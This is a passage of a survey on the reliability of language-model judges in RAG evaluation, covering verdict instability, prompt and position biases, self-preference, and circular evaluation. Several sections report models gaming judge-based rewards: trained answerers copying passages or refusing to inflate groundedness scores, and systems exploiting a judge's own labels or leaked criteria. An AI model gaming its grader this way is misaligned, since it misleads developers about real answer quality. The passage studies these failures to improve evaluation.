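Verdict flips can be concentrated in a few prompts, which an average flip rate hides. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 general chat prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. On 40 prompts it gave the same verdict every time. On the other ten, two randomly chosen runs disagreed 32% of the time, giving an average flip rate of 6.4% over all 50. The rate also varies widely between judges. In a larger test with 500 prompts and ten models, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5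 and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of running the judge again.

Averages over many answers are much steadier than single verdicts. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, GPT-OSS 120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers didn't get the same score every time, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top one, top three and top five models in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less steady, and each judge's top three or top five differed in about half of its pairs of runs.

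### When the system's answer changes too

A RAG system can answer the same question differently each time. If a developer generates new answers before each round of grading, the scores will vary because of the system as well as the judge.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed assistant that answers questions about product documentation. The assistant is agentic, meaning it decides what to search for and how many searches to run. The researchers asked it 739 questions ten times each, without changing the model, the documents or the settings. It found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. This measure only checks whether the correct page is among the results, so the 18.5-point gap comes from the assistant, not from a judge.

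A language model then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs and found 8,092 pairs that differed in meaning, about a quarter of the total. In 43.9% of these, the two runs first diverged in retrieval, often because they started with a different number of searches. For example, when asked about admin and usage reporting, the assistant made four searches in one run, including one on audit logs, and three in another. In 185 pairs, the retrieval steps were the same but the answers contradicted each other on a fact.

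Systems that make fewer decisions may vary less. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested three systems on 20 questions, running each question three times at temperature zero. Labels were consistent on all 20 questions for a system that retrieved passages by embedding similarity. They were inconsistent on two questions for a system that searched a graph of linked entities, and on seven for one that wrote database queries. A single test of the database-query system could record an honest refusal where another run would produce a false statement.

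To measure the judge's variation alone, a developer can save the answers and grade the same ones repeatedly. To estimate how good the system usually is, the developer also needs several answers to each question. If the system generates n answers to a question and the judge grades each one m times, the variance of the average score is

σ_s² / n + σ_j² / (n × m)

where σ_s² is the variance between answers and σ_j² is the variance between gradings of the same answer. Suppose σ_s² is 0.04 and σ_j² is 0.01. Grading one answer five times gives a variance of 0.042, while grading five answers once each gives 0.010 for the same number of judge calls.

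Average scores can be steady here too. Over ten runs of *MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026), a method that tests RAG systems with simulated conversations, average faithfulness stayed between 0.70 and 0.73, and average correctness between 0.60 and 0.66. A customer who asks the same question twice may still get different answers.

### Changing the prompt

Teams that grade the same quality often write different prompts for it. *Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ConsJudge, a method that uses disagreements between a judge's verdicts under different prompts to train the judge. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and several candidate answers, and picks the best and worst candidates. It repeats this under eight prompts, each naming one or more of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence, and whether the answer means the same as the reference.

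An embedding model turns the eight written judgements into vectors, and each judgement gets a consistency score:

S_i = (1/k) × Σ cos(Emb(r_i), Emb(r_j))

Here r_i is the judgement being scored, r_j is each judgement in turn, Emb converts a text to a vector and k is the number of prompts. The highest-scoring judgement becomes a good example and the lowest-scoring a bad one. The researchers then train the judge with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts.

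The method assumes that a judgement that differs from the rest is wrong, which isn't always true. The prompts differ in their instructions as well as their wording, and the only judgement that mentions completeness might be the only one that points out a missing condition. The score also compares whole texts, including the reasoning, so two similarly worded judgements can both score well even if they favour different answers.

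Training raised the average consistency score of a judge built on Qwen2.5 14B from 0.83 to 0.93 on one set of questions. But the training rewards consistency, so the accuracy of the judge's choices is better evidence. The table shows how often the judge's top-ranked answer was correct, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Version of the judge | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConsJudge | 52.3% | 53.6% |
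| Trained on randomly chosen judgements | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| ConsJudge without the reference answer | 41.1% | 46.6% |

Choosing consistent judgements improved accuracy by 1.9 points for one model and 0.3 for the other. Giving the judge a reference answer made a difference of 11 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues also used ConsJudge to train answering models, whose average scores were 0.2 to 2.1 points higher than those of models trained with the untrained judge. They checked the quality of the judgements by comparing them with those of a larger model, GLM-4-plus, not with people's.

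An example from the ConsJudge paper shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. The question is what virulence factors anthrax has, meaning the features that allow it to cause disease. The reference answer is "Bacillus anthracis", which is just the name of the bacterium. The untrained judge preferred an answer that listed lethal factor, edema factor and antiphagocytic factor. ConsJudge preferred one that described the factors as proteins produced by Bacillus anthracis. The researchers count this as the correct choice, although the answer with the list is more useful to someone who asked the question.

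Some verdicts would change even if the judge were given the same prompt again, so the effect of wording has to be measured against that baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges' sensitivity to prompts, describes earlier work on safety rubrics that counts only the changes in excess of the baseline. For example, if a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when the same prompt is rerun and 8% when the prompt is reworded, the rewording accounts for about 3 percentage points.

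### Changing the layout or phrasing of an answer

Tests that edit the answer also need a baseline. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that rewrites responses without changing their content. It can alter the spacing or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter. It also submits identical copies, which can serve as the baseline.

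The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on several tasks, none of which involved RAG. The table covers three: grading school essays from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE), spotting harmful content (HarmBench) and judging responses to requests that could threaten public safety (FORTRESS). Each figure is the share of verdicts that matched the expected score, averaged over the four judges.

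| What the judge received | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes. The HarmBench results support this, since the judges did 7 to 18 points worse after layout changes than on identical copies, and no worse after paraphrasing. On FORTRESS the pattern is reversed, and the judges did 26 points worse after paraphrasing but at most 11 points worse after layout changes. On the essays, the judges did so badly on identical copies that the layout results show no clear harm. Each test used only about ten items per judge, so even the larger gaps are uncertain.

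### Replacing the judge

Model providers retire old versions, so a developer may have to change judges even if the old one worked well. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges of the same answers. None of the MiniMax updates produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, only the upgrade from 1.7B to 4B did, and only on two datasets.

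The dataset closest to RAG consisted of 200 technical answers from NVIDIA's Judge's Verdict study. Qwen3 1.7B matched the human label on 59.5% of them and Qwen3 32B on 53.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the larger model may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better judge either. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest of the four judges and had the highest average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS.

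Two judges with the same accuracy can still disagree on many answers. To compare judges, Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the items that only one of the two judges got right. Suppose a new judge grades the same 1,000 answers as an old one, correcting 50 of its mistakes and making 50 new ones. Accuracy stays the same, so the test shows no difference, but 100 verdicts have changed.

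A new judge can also change the outcome of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests how models answer questions that their source material covers only in part, and counts the claims they add. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the figure for added claims was about the same for Haiku's own answers (0.25) and a Llama model's (0.26). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the figures rose to 0.56 for Haiku and 0.41 for Llama. On another measure, Haiku scored 0.10 higher than Llama over 30 cases when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19), but this advantage depended on the judge.

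Even a minor update to the judge model can change its verdicts. In Ayyagari's test on general chat prompts, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Sonnet judges disagreed about 18–29% of the pairs, although a length limit cut off some of the answers, which may have affected these figures. A developer who changes judges should therefore regrade the old system's answers with the new judge before comparing them with the new system's.

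### The order of two answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. One proposed cause is that most language models process text in one direction, so the judge can use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Models may also have learned from their training data to favour certain positions.

The standard test for position bias is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges with MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity*. They measured bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before replying, so these models might behave differently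 in ordinary use.

Qwen3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with an agreement of 0.992 between runs. It repeated nearly all its verdicts, including those that depended on the order of the answers. Repeating the test without swapping the answers would therefore have made it look very reliable.

Answer order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its average bias is near zero, because favouring the first answer on some close calls and the second on others cancels out in the average. The share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places is more informative. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that this share was 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B. It also depends on difficulty. For Llama 3.3 70B, Norman and colleagues found a rate of 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

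Another test is to give the judge two copies of the same answer, which should always be a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* with two Qwen judges on 102 items, under a neutral and a strict prompt, and neither judge ever preferred one copy. But this test may be too easy. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers. The researchers then gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. In 58 of them, it chose the answer in the same position before and after the two answers were swapped.

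All of these figures come from general chat and instruction-following data. Most RAG metrics grade one answer at a time, so they avoid this bias, but it could affect a developer who asks a judge to compare answers from two chatbots. The usual precaution is to judge the pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of judge calls.

### Longer answers

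People often prefer longer answers, perhaps because they look more thorough, and a model trained on people's preferences may learn to reward length itself. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict in the general chat data. They found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges and suggest that this bias is now much smaller than it was in 2023.

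That result doesn't show how a judge would react to an answer made longer but no better. If the longer answers in the data were worse, a preference for length and a preference for quality could cancel out. Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by adding the same harmless padding to answers in LLMBar. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, so the stronger judges showed less bias but still some.

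In RAG, a longer answer can also score higher without any bias in the judge. Under Ragas faithfulness, the shop's answer has one supported claim out of three. If it ended with "So you have 30 days to bring it back," the judge could extract this as a fourth claim and mark it supported. The score would rise from 1/3 to 2/4, although the customer has learned nothing new. Tuning a system to raise this score could therefore make its answers repetitive.

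### A judge grading its own model's answers

When a judge gives high marks to answers from its own model, it may be favouring them, or they may be better. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) separate these two explanations for high groundedness scores by planting a known error in the passages. They began with 300 questions from GaRAGe, a collection with passages and human-written answers. For each question, a language model picked a fact the answer depended on and changed it in every passage where it appeared. In one passage, a 48% rise in attendance at the WNBA, the women's basketball league, became a 35% rise.

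Of the 300 altered sets, 275 passed all the checks, including a check that no trace of the original fact remained. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered each question from the altered passages. In the basketball example, GPT-5.4 repeated the false 35%. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing about the alteration or who had written the answer. Hiding the author matters because a label about authorship or date can change a verdict without the judge mentioning it in its explanation.

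The table gives each judge's F1 score for detecting answers that adopted the planted claim. Here, precision is the share of flagged answers that adopted the claim, and recall is the share of answers adopting the claim that the judge flagged.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
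| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 81.4 | 87.9 |

Judges average an F1 of 84.4 when they grade their own model's answers and 83.4 when they grade other models' answers. This comparison does not separate the judges' behaviour from differences between the answers. Grok refused to answer or said that the evidence was insufficient 24.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.4, and all three judges had their lowest F1 scores on Grok's answers.

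Selvam and Ghosh therefore compare the judges on the same answer:

Δ_a = Y_g,a − ½ × Σ Y_j,a

To test whether judges favour their own model's answers, each verdict is scored 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the average score from the other two judges is subtracted from the score given by the model that wrote the answer. If GPT-5.4 misses an error in its own answer and both of the others catch it, the difference is −1, or −100 percentage points. Over all the answers that adopted the planted claim, the average difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). Judges were therefore about as likely to catch these errors in their own model's answers as the other judges were, although the interval is also consistent with a small amount of favouritism.

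The averages for each answering model are −3.8 points for GPT-5.4, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini's average is high because it was the strictest judge of every model's answers, not only its own. Its recall was about 6 points higher than the other judges' on its own answers, and also about 6 points higher, on average, on the answers by GPT-5.4 and Grok. The overall average largely cancels out such differences in strictness, because each model judges both its own answers and the others'.

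The judges caught the false claim 84.6% of the time when an answer simply adopted it, but only 66.7% of the time when an answer gave both the true and the false version, although there were just 45 answers of the second kind.

The judges also appeared to raise 209 false alarms on answers that hadn't adopted the planted claim. Most were on answers that declined to respond or described the evidence as contradictory. Such answers can still be wrong about the original passages, and the judges had instructions to flag any factual error, but the experiment's labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim. A person reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. In one case, GPT-5.4 had attributed a change in lease accounting to the US financial regulator, the SEC, when the source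 credited the accounting standards board.

On answers that avoided the planted claim, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (95% interval −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to the narrow labels, not to leniency. The labels explain why correct flags counted as false alarms, but not why judges flagged their own model less often. If most of the flags were correct, a judge that raises fewer may be missing real errors. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged cases, but that sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

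Research on open-ended tasks more often finds that judges favour their own model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites several such studies and looks at writing style and later training as ways to reduce the effect. Ayyagari's chat data contain a possible example, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four judges to rank itself above Qwen3 235B. Often nothing in the material settles which of two chat replies is better, so a familiar style can influence the verdict. A groundedness judge can check an answer's figure of 35% against the 48% given in the passage, so style has much less influence. Selvam and Ghosh also cite an earlier study of fact-centred RAG that found no significant self-preference.

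The result may not extend to every RAG grade. A judge that rates overall helpfulness still makes an open-ended judgement when the answer comes from retrieved passages, and deciding what counts as an added claim can also require interpretation. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, changing the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the figure for added claims by 0.31 on Haiku's answers and 0.15 on Llama's. Haiku may have graded its own answers leniently, but Haiku and Llama also write differently, and the data can't separate these explanations. The planted errors in Eval-Pair Matrix were mostly clear contradictions, such as a wrong number or name. A judge could grade its own model's answers fairly on those errors and still overlook a missing condition, like the receipt in the shop's answer.

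## What happens when systems are built or trained against the judge?

Selvam and Ghosh found no robust sign that judges overlook planted errors in their own model's answers, but the answering models they tested had not been adapted to the judge. Developers often do adapt their systems to the judge by rewriting prompts until the score rises, building the judge's checks into the system, or training the answering model on the score. An evaluation is circular if the same model, prompt or criteria help both to produce the answers and to grade them. A high score may then mean only that the answers have the features the judge looks for.

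Suppose the shop adds its groundedness judge to the chatbot, which now withholds every answer the judge flags. Of the 100 answers that people labelled, the judge flagged 6 and passed 94, including 6 ungrounded ones. If the shop grades those 94 with the same judge, and the judge repeats its verdicts, they all pass. The reported share of grounded answers rises from 94% to 100%, while the true share rises from 90% to just under 94%. The judge can't find the remaining errors because they are the ones it missed the first time.

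### Can a model's relevance labels replace people's?

The best-documented dispute about circularity concerns the relevance of retrieved passages. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could replace the human assessors in the retrieval part of TREC 2024. They used UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a Microsoft Bing method, in which GPT-4o grades each passage from 0 to 3. NIST assessors graded the passages for 27 topics without help. The queries came from recent Bing logs, and the organisers released them only a few weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

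GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, marking an average of 108 passages per topic as irrelevant, compared with their 172. But the two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the teams' 77 runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Letting assessors edit the model's labels, or showing them only the passages it hadn't rejected, didn't appear to bring the rankings closer. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for comparing runs.

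Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute this. They point out that some runs were so weak that any method would have put them near the bottom, which raises tau. Among the 20 best runs by the assessors' labels, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. Some of that is noise from having only 27 topics, and two groups of people would probably also disagree more about 20 good systems than about systems of mixed quality. Still, a researcher who wants to show that a new method beats the best existing ones needs labels that rank the best systems correctly.

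Their more basic argument is that grading passages for relevance is the same task as ranking them. TREC lets teams use any automatic method to order their passages, so a team could use UMBRELA itself. If UMBRELA also supplies the labels, an ordering based on its grades gets a perfect score by definition. A ranker that corrected one of UMBRELA's mistakes would lose points for doing so.

Clarke's team had submitted a run, uwc1, designed to exploit this weakness. It used GPT-4o to grade and compare passages gathered from 15 preliminary runs. It ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by the assessors' labels. Using a judge inside a system can also bring real improvement. Another of the team's runs used a relevance prompt to reorder the track's baseline results, which raised the baseline from 9th to 4th by the assessors' labels.

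To see what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz reordered the passages in every submitted run according to UMBRELA's grades. They then scored the reordered runs once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the assessors' labels.

| Runs compared | Tau, runs as submitted | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

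Most of the lost agreement was in the wider field, since agreement about the best runs was already poor. Among the top five reordered runs, tau fell to −0.40, so the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for 7 of the 10 pairs. Twelve runs had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. These inflated scores are stronger evidence than the negative tau, because the best runs were so close together by the assessors' labels that their order is uncertain. The simulation is an extreme case, since every system used the same labels that it was later scored with.

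The two papers are mostly about different situations. Upadhyay and colleagues showed that automatic labels ranked the systems of 2024 well, but few of those systems contained a judge. Clarke and Dietz worry about later systems, which researchers will test on the same collections and which are more likely to contain a judge. They predict that automatic labels will rank systems less well as this happens.

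*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) turned eight rerankers from three families into judges to test whether they would favour their own results. Each judge graded a keyword search on its own and the same search followed by each of the eight rerankers. The judges tended to rate their own reranker highest, followed by others from the same family. Yet when they ranked runs that other teams had submitted to TREC, they often agreed closely with the assessors. For the 2023 runs, on a measure covering the first 100 results, Rank1-14B reached a tau of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for UMBRELA. A developer could therefore validate a judge on other people's systems, find close agreement with assessors, and still have a judge that favours the developer's own system.

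Training a retriever on a judge model's labels can amplify the judge's biases. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the retriever learns to return what the judge rates as relevant.

### When the system knows the criteria

Evaluation can also become circular when a system is built with knowledge of the nuggets or the judge's prompt. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a RAG system gains from that knowledge. The TREC 2024 task was to write cited reports for 19 requests, using ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors wrote all the nuggets without a model's help, usually 10 to 20 per request. The judge, AutoARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each sentence covered a nugget and whether the cited document supported the sentence.

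The researchers built a system called Crucible on the same Llama model. The basic version writes its own nuggets from the retrieved documents and assembles a report from sentences that address those nuggets. Other versions were also given the judge's prompts, the assessors' nuggets, or both. The percentages in the table are relative to the basic version.

| What Crucible knew | Effect on the judge's scores |
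| --- | --- |
| The citation prompt | Citation support rose 18–20% |
| The nugget-matching prompt | Nuggets per sentence rose 11–140%, depending on report length |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose 44–59% |
| The prompts and the nuggets | Scores of 0.97–0.99 for nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, relevant sentences and citation support |

A system that had the nuggets would score well with human graders too, so that result is about leaked criteria in general. Leaks are a particular concern in RAG because a model may be able to guess the nuggets. Crucible, for example, independently generated one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff. Guessing is presumably easier when a model wrote the nuggets, as with the AutoNuggetizer. But the experiment assumed a perfect guess, so it gives an upper limit on what systems gain in practice,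 not an estimate.

It is also unclear how much the reports really improved. The researchers compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic version and one from a version with the prompts and nuggets, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, though one researcher found the second report's citations more faithful.

In the RAGTIME track at TREC 2025, the team filtered sentences with AutoARGUE's citation check, which raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 under the same judge. The team's different approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the team's methods. The tracks set different tasks, and RAGTIME's judge also gave other runs high scores, so circularity may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the team's RAGTIME scores were too close together to help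 in choosing between its approaches.

### Why training on groundedness leads to copying

Developers can also train an answering model directly on a score. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. The model will tend to learn any easy way to raise the score, even if nobody intended to exploit the judge.

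For groundedness, the easy way is to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that a sentence taken from the passages has support almost by construction. In RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers that people have labelled, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. The groundedness of an answer is then

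R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c is the share of copied sentences with support, and s_a is the share of the model's own sentences with support. At the RAGTruth rates, a model that copies nothing scores 0.88 and one that copies everything scores 0.98, even though its own writing is no more reliable.

The judge is right that copied sentences are grounded, but they may not answer the question. If a reader asks whether a drug shortens hospital stays, and the model copies a sentence saying that 120 patients took part in the trial, the answer is grounded but useless.

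Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B to increase the share of its sentences that a small checking model labelled as supported. They tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

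| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Groundedness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three trained models scored higher on groundedness than the original and gave fewer of the expected answers. With the copying penalty, the model refused most questions, and two thirds of its sentences said so little that the question alone supported them. For example, it replied to a question about a song with "The song was released."

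A model can learn to copy even if the judge takes no part in the training. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained answering models on word-based measures that take little compute, as proxies for the qualities that reference-free judges grade. On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the original model's accuracy was 0.51. Models trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21, counting only answers that the model stated itself. Random guessing would score about 0.33, so many of the trained models' responses probably contained no verdict.

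Models that copied more were generally less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74 across twelve retrained models. When a model gave its own answer before the copied text, the copying left the answer intact and only added clutter. Some models learned to repeat the question, which also raised their scores but didn't reduce accuracy. The copying appeared in three model families. It also appeared with papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorised text can't explain it.

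One common fix, a capped penalty for badly formatted answers, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step, separately and together, over six matched sets of training runs. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone but 0.99 with the penalty.

### Answers without a score

Ragas faithfulness also returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. This may be because the judge finds no statements to check. Software that averages only the available scores leaves out a large and unrepresentative share of the answers.

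Missing scores can reverse a comparison between two models, and the average of the remaining scores doesn't show whether they would. Suppose each model answers 100 questions. Ragas scores 95 of the original model's answers, with an average of 0.80, and 65 of the trained model's, with an average of 0.95. If every unscored answer counted as 0, the original model would average 0.76 and the trained model 0.62. If every unscored answer counted as 1, the averages would be 0.81 and 0.97.

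A developer who publishes the number of unscored answers and both of these limits can avoid being misled, and this needs no further model calls. It doesn't detect copying, though. Ragas still scored 59–72% of the heavy copiers' answers, and copied text that gets a score usually gets a high one.

### How well the safeguards work

The evidence is strongest for checking systems against labels that neither the judge nor the system produced. The assessors' labels exposed uwc1, and PubMedQA's known answers showed that copying reduced accuracy. But people have to form their own opinions before they see the model's. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) therefore proposes that people write the nuggets and a model match them to answers. Human-written nuggets are not enough if the system can access them, as Crucible's near-perfect scores show.

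Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that hide the prompts and nuggets from developers, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does. Their experiment shows how much scores can rise after a leak, but it doesn't test how well secrecy works. The uwc1 run suggests that hiding the prompt offers limited protection. It used the same model as UMBRELA with a different prompt, and still ranked 23 places higher under UMBRELA's labels than under the assessors'.

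Using a different model as the judge is easier. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating nuggets automatically, relies on the difference between Claude and Llama models to guard against circularity. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but Meng and colleagues found that models from different families can share some biases. Rerankers that don't write out their reasoning were biased toward other rerankers of that kind, even from another family, over those that do.

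A new judge also won't expose copying if it grades the same quality as the old one. Pham and colleagues used two checkers that were not used in training, and both still generally rated copied sentences as better supported than sentences the models wrote themselves. It was more revealing to have two other language models compare whole answers and choose the one that would serve a reader better. Answers from models trained with the drift penalty won only about 43% of comparisons with the original models' answers, and answers from models trained with the copying penalty won 31–35%. These figures are averages over four answering models and five sets of questions, with ties counted as half a win.

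Developers who want to train on groundedness can also change what they reward. Choosing a more accurate checker may not be enough. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers as rewards for a medical RAG system. Whether a checker provided a usable training signal depended on how much its verdicts varied during training, not on its accuracy in separate tests. GRPO uses differences in score within a group of answers, so a checker that gives them all the same score provides no training signal.

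Pham and colleagues' alternative gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question, and that the passages support. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across the same models and question sets, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%. The evaluators that produced these figures had no role in the training. When people checked one new model's answers to 250 questions, they found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the original model. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, people preferred the new model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest.

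The method still has gaps that a system could exploit. Its copying test looks for matching runs of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. Most of the trained models, however, produced fewer such paraphrases than they did before training. Because the reward gives no credit for declining to answer, the models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

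## Why does a judge's written explanation not show how the score was reached?

Nothing in the way a model writes an explanation forces it to name what determined the score, even when the explanation is plausible. The judge that Zeloni and colleagues found to be barely better than chance gave a plausible explanation with every verdict. A developer who suspects that a chatbot has learned to get high scores by copying will probably read the explanations to see what the judge rewards. That is reasonable, but the explanations may not show it.

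### Four meanings of "transparent"

Suppose a judge gives the shop's answer 2 out of 5 and adds, "The answer is clear and covers both parts of the question, but it goes beyond the source and could mislead customers." This explanation is true and most readers would accept it, but it isn't transparent in any of the four senses people usually have in mind.

| What "transparent" can mean | What the shop would need to see | What that would leave open |
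| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated criteria | A rule, such as "an answer that contradicts the policy scores at most 2" | Whether the judge followed the rule |
| A pointer to evidence | "Any item" next to "sale items are excluded" | Whether this contradiction lowered the score |
| A faithful rationale | The factors that determined the score, even improper ones such as the answer's length | Whether the score is right |
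| A procedure others can rerun | The model version, prompt, settings, passages and formula | Why the judge gave each verdict |

The explanation gives no scoring rule, so a reader can't tell why the mark is 2 and not 3. "Goes beyond the source" could refer to the sale items, the refund time or both, and the explanation doesn't quote the answer to show which. The judge may actually have given the low mark because the answer was short. Another team couldn't reproduce the mark either, because the explanation doesn't give the model or the prompt.

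A judge can have some of these properties without the others. A judge that answers only Yes or No under a published prompt is easy to rerun but gives no reasons. Ragas faithfulness lets a reader check the list of statements and the division that produces the score, but each Yes or No still comes from a model call. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that written reasoning can faithfully reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. For example, a judge might misread the limit in the passage as 13 days, wrongly fail the shop's answer for giving a 30-day limit, and accurately report that as its reason.

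### Where the score and the explanation come from

A language model writes each piece of text on the basis of everything before it. If x is the prompt, v the verdict and r the rationale, a judge that gives its verdict first produces

v from P(v | x), then r from P(r | x, v)

The model writes the rationale after the verdict, as text that fits both the prompt and that verdict. The rationale can't have influenced the verdict, so it can only justify the verdict afterward. If a developer typed in the opposite verdict and let the model continue, the model would probably justify that one instead.

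Asking for the rationale first reverses the order:

r from P(r | x), then v from P(v | x, r)

Now the rationale can affect the verdict, which is an improvement. But the second expression still contains x, so something in the prompt can also affect the verdict directly, without appearing in the rationale. It can shape the rationale too. A judge that tends to mark down short answers might first list the faults of the shop's answer, then give a low mark that follows from the list.

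A holistic score is also hard to interpret because it combines several qualities in unknown proportions. A 2 could mean 2 for groundedness and 2 for clarity, or 1 for groundedness and 5 for clarity, with groundedness counting three times as much. The developer can write the weights into the prompt, but the judge may not apply them. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models used their own interpretations of the criteria instead of the ones in the prompt, and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. In another study they cite, judges gave some criteria much more weight than others without being told to.

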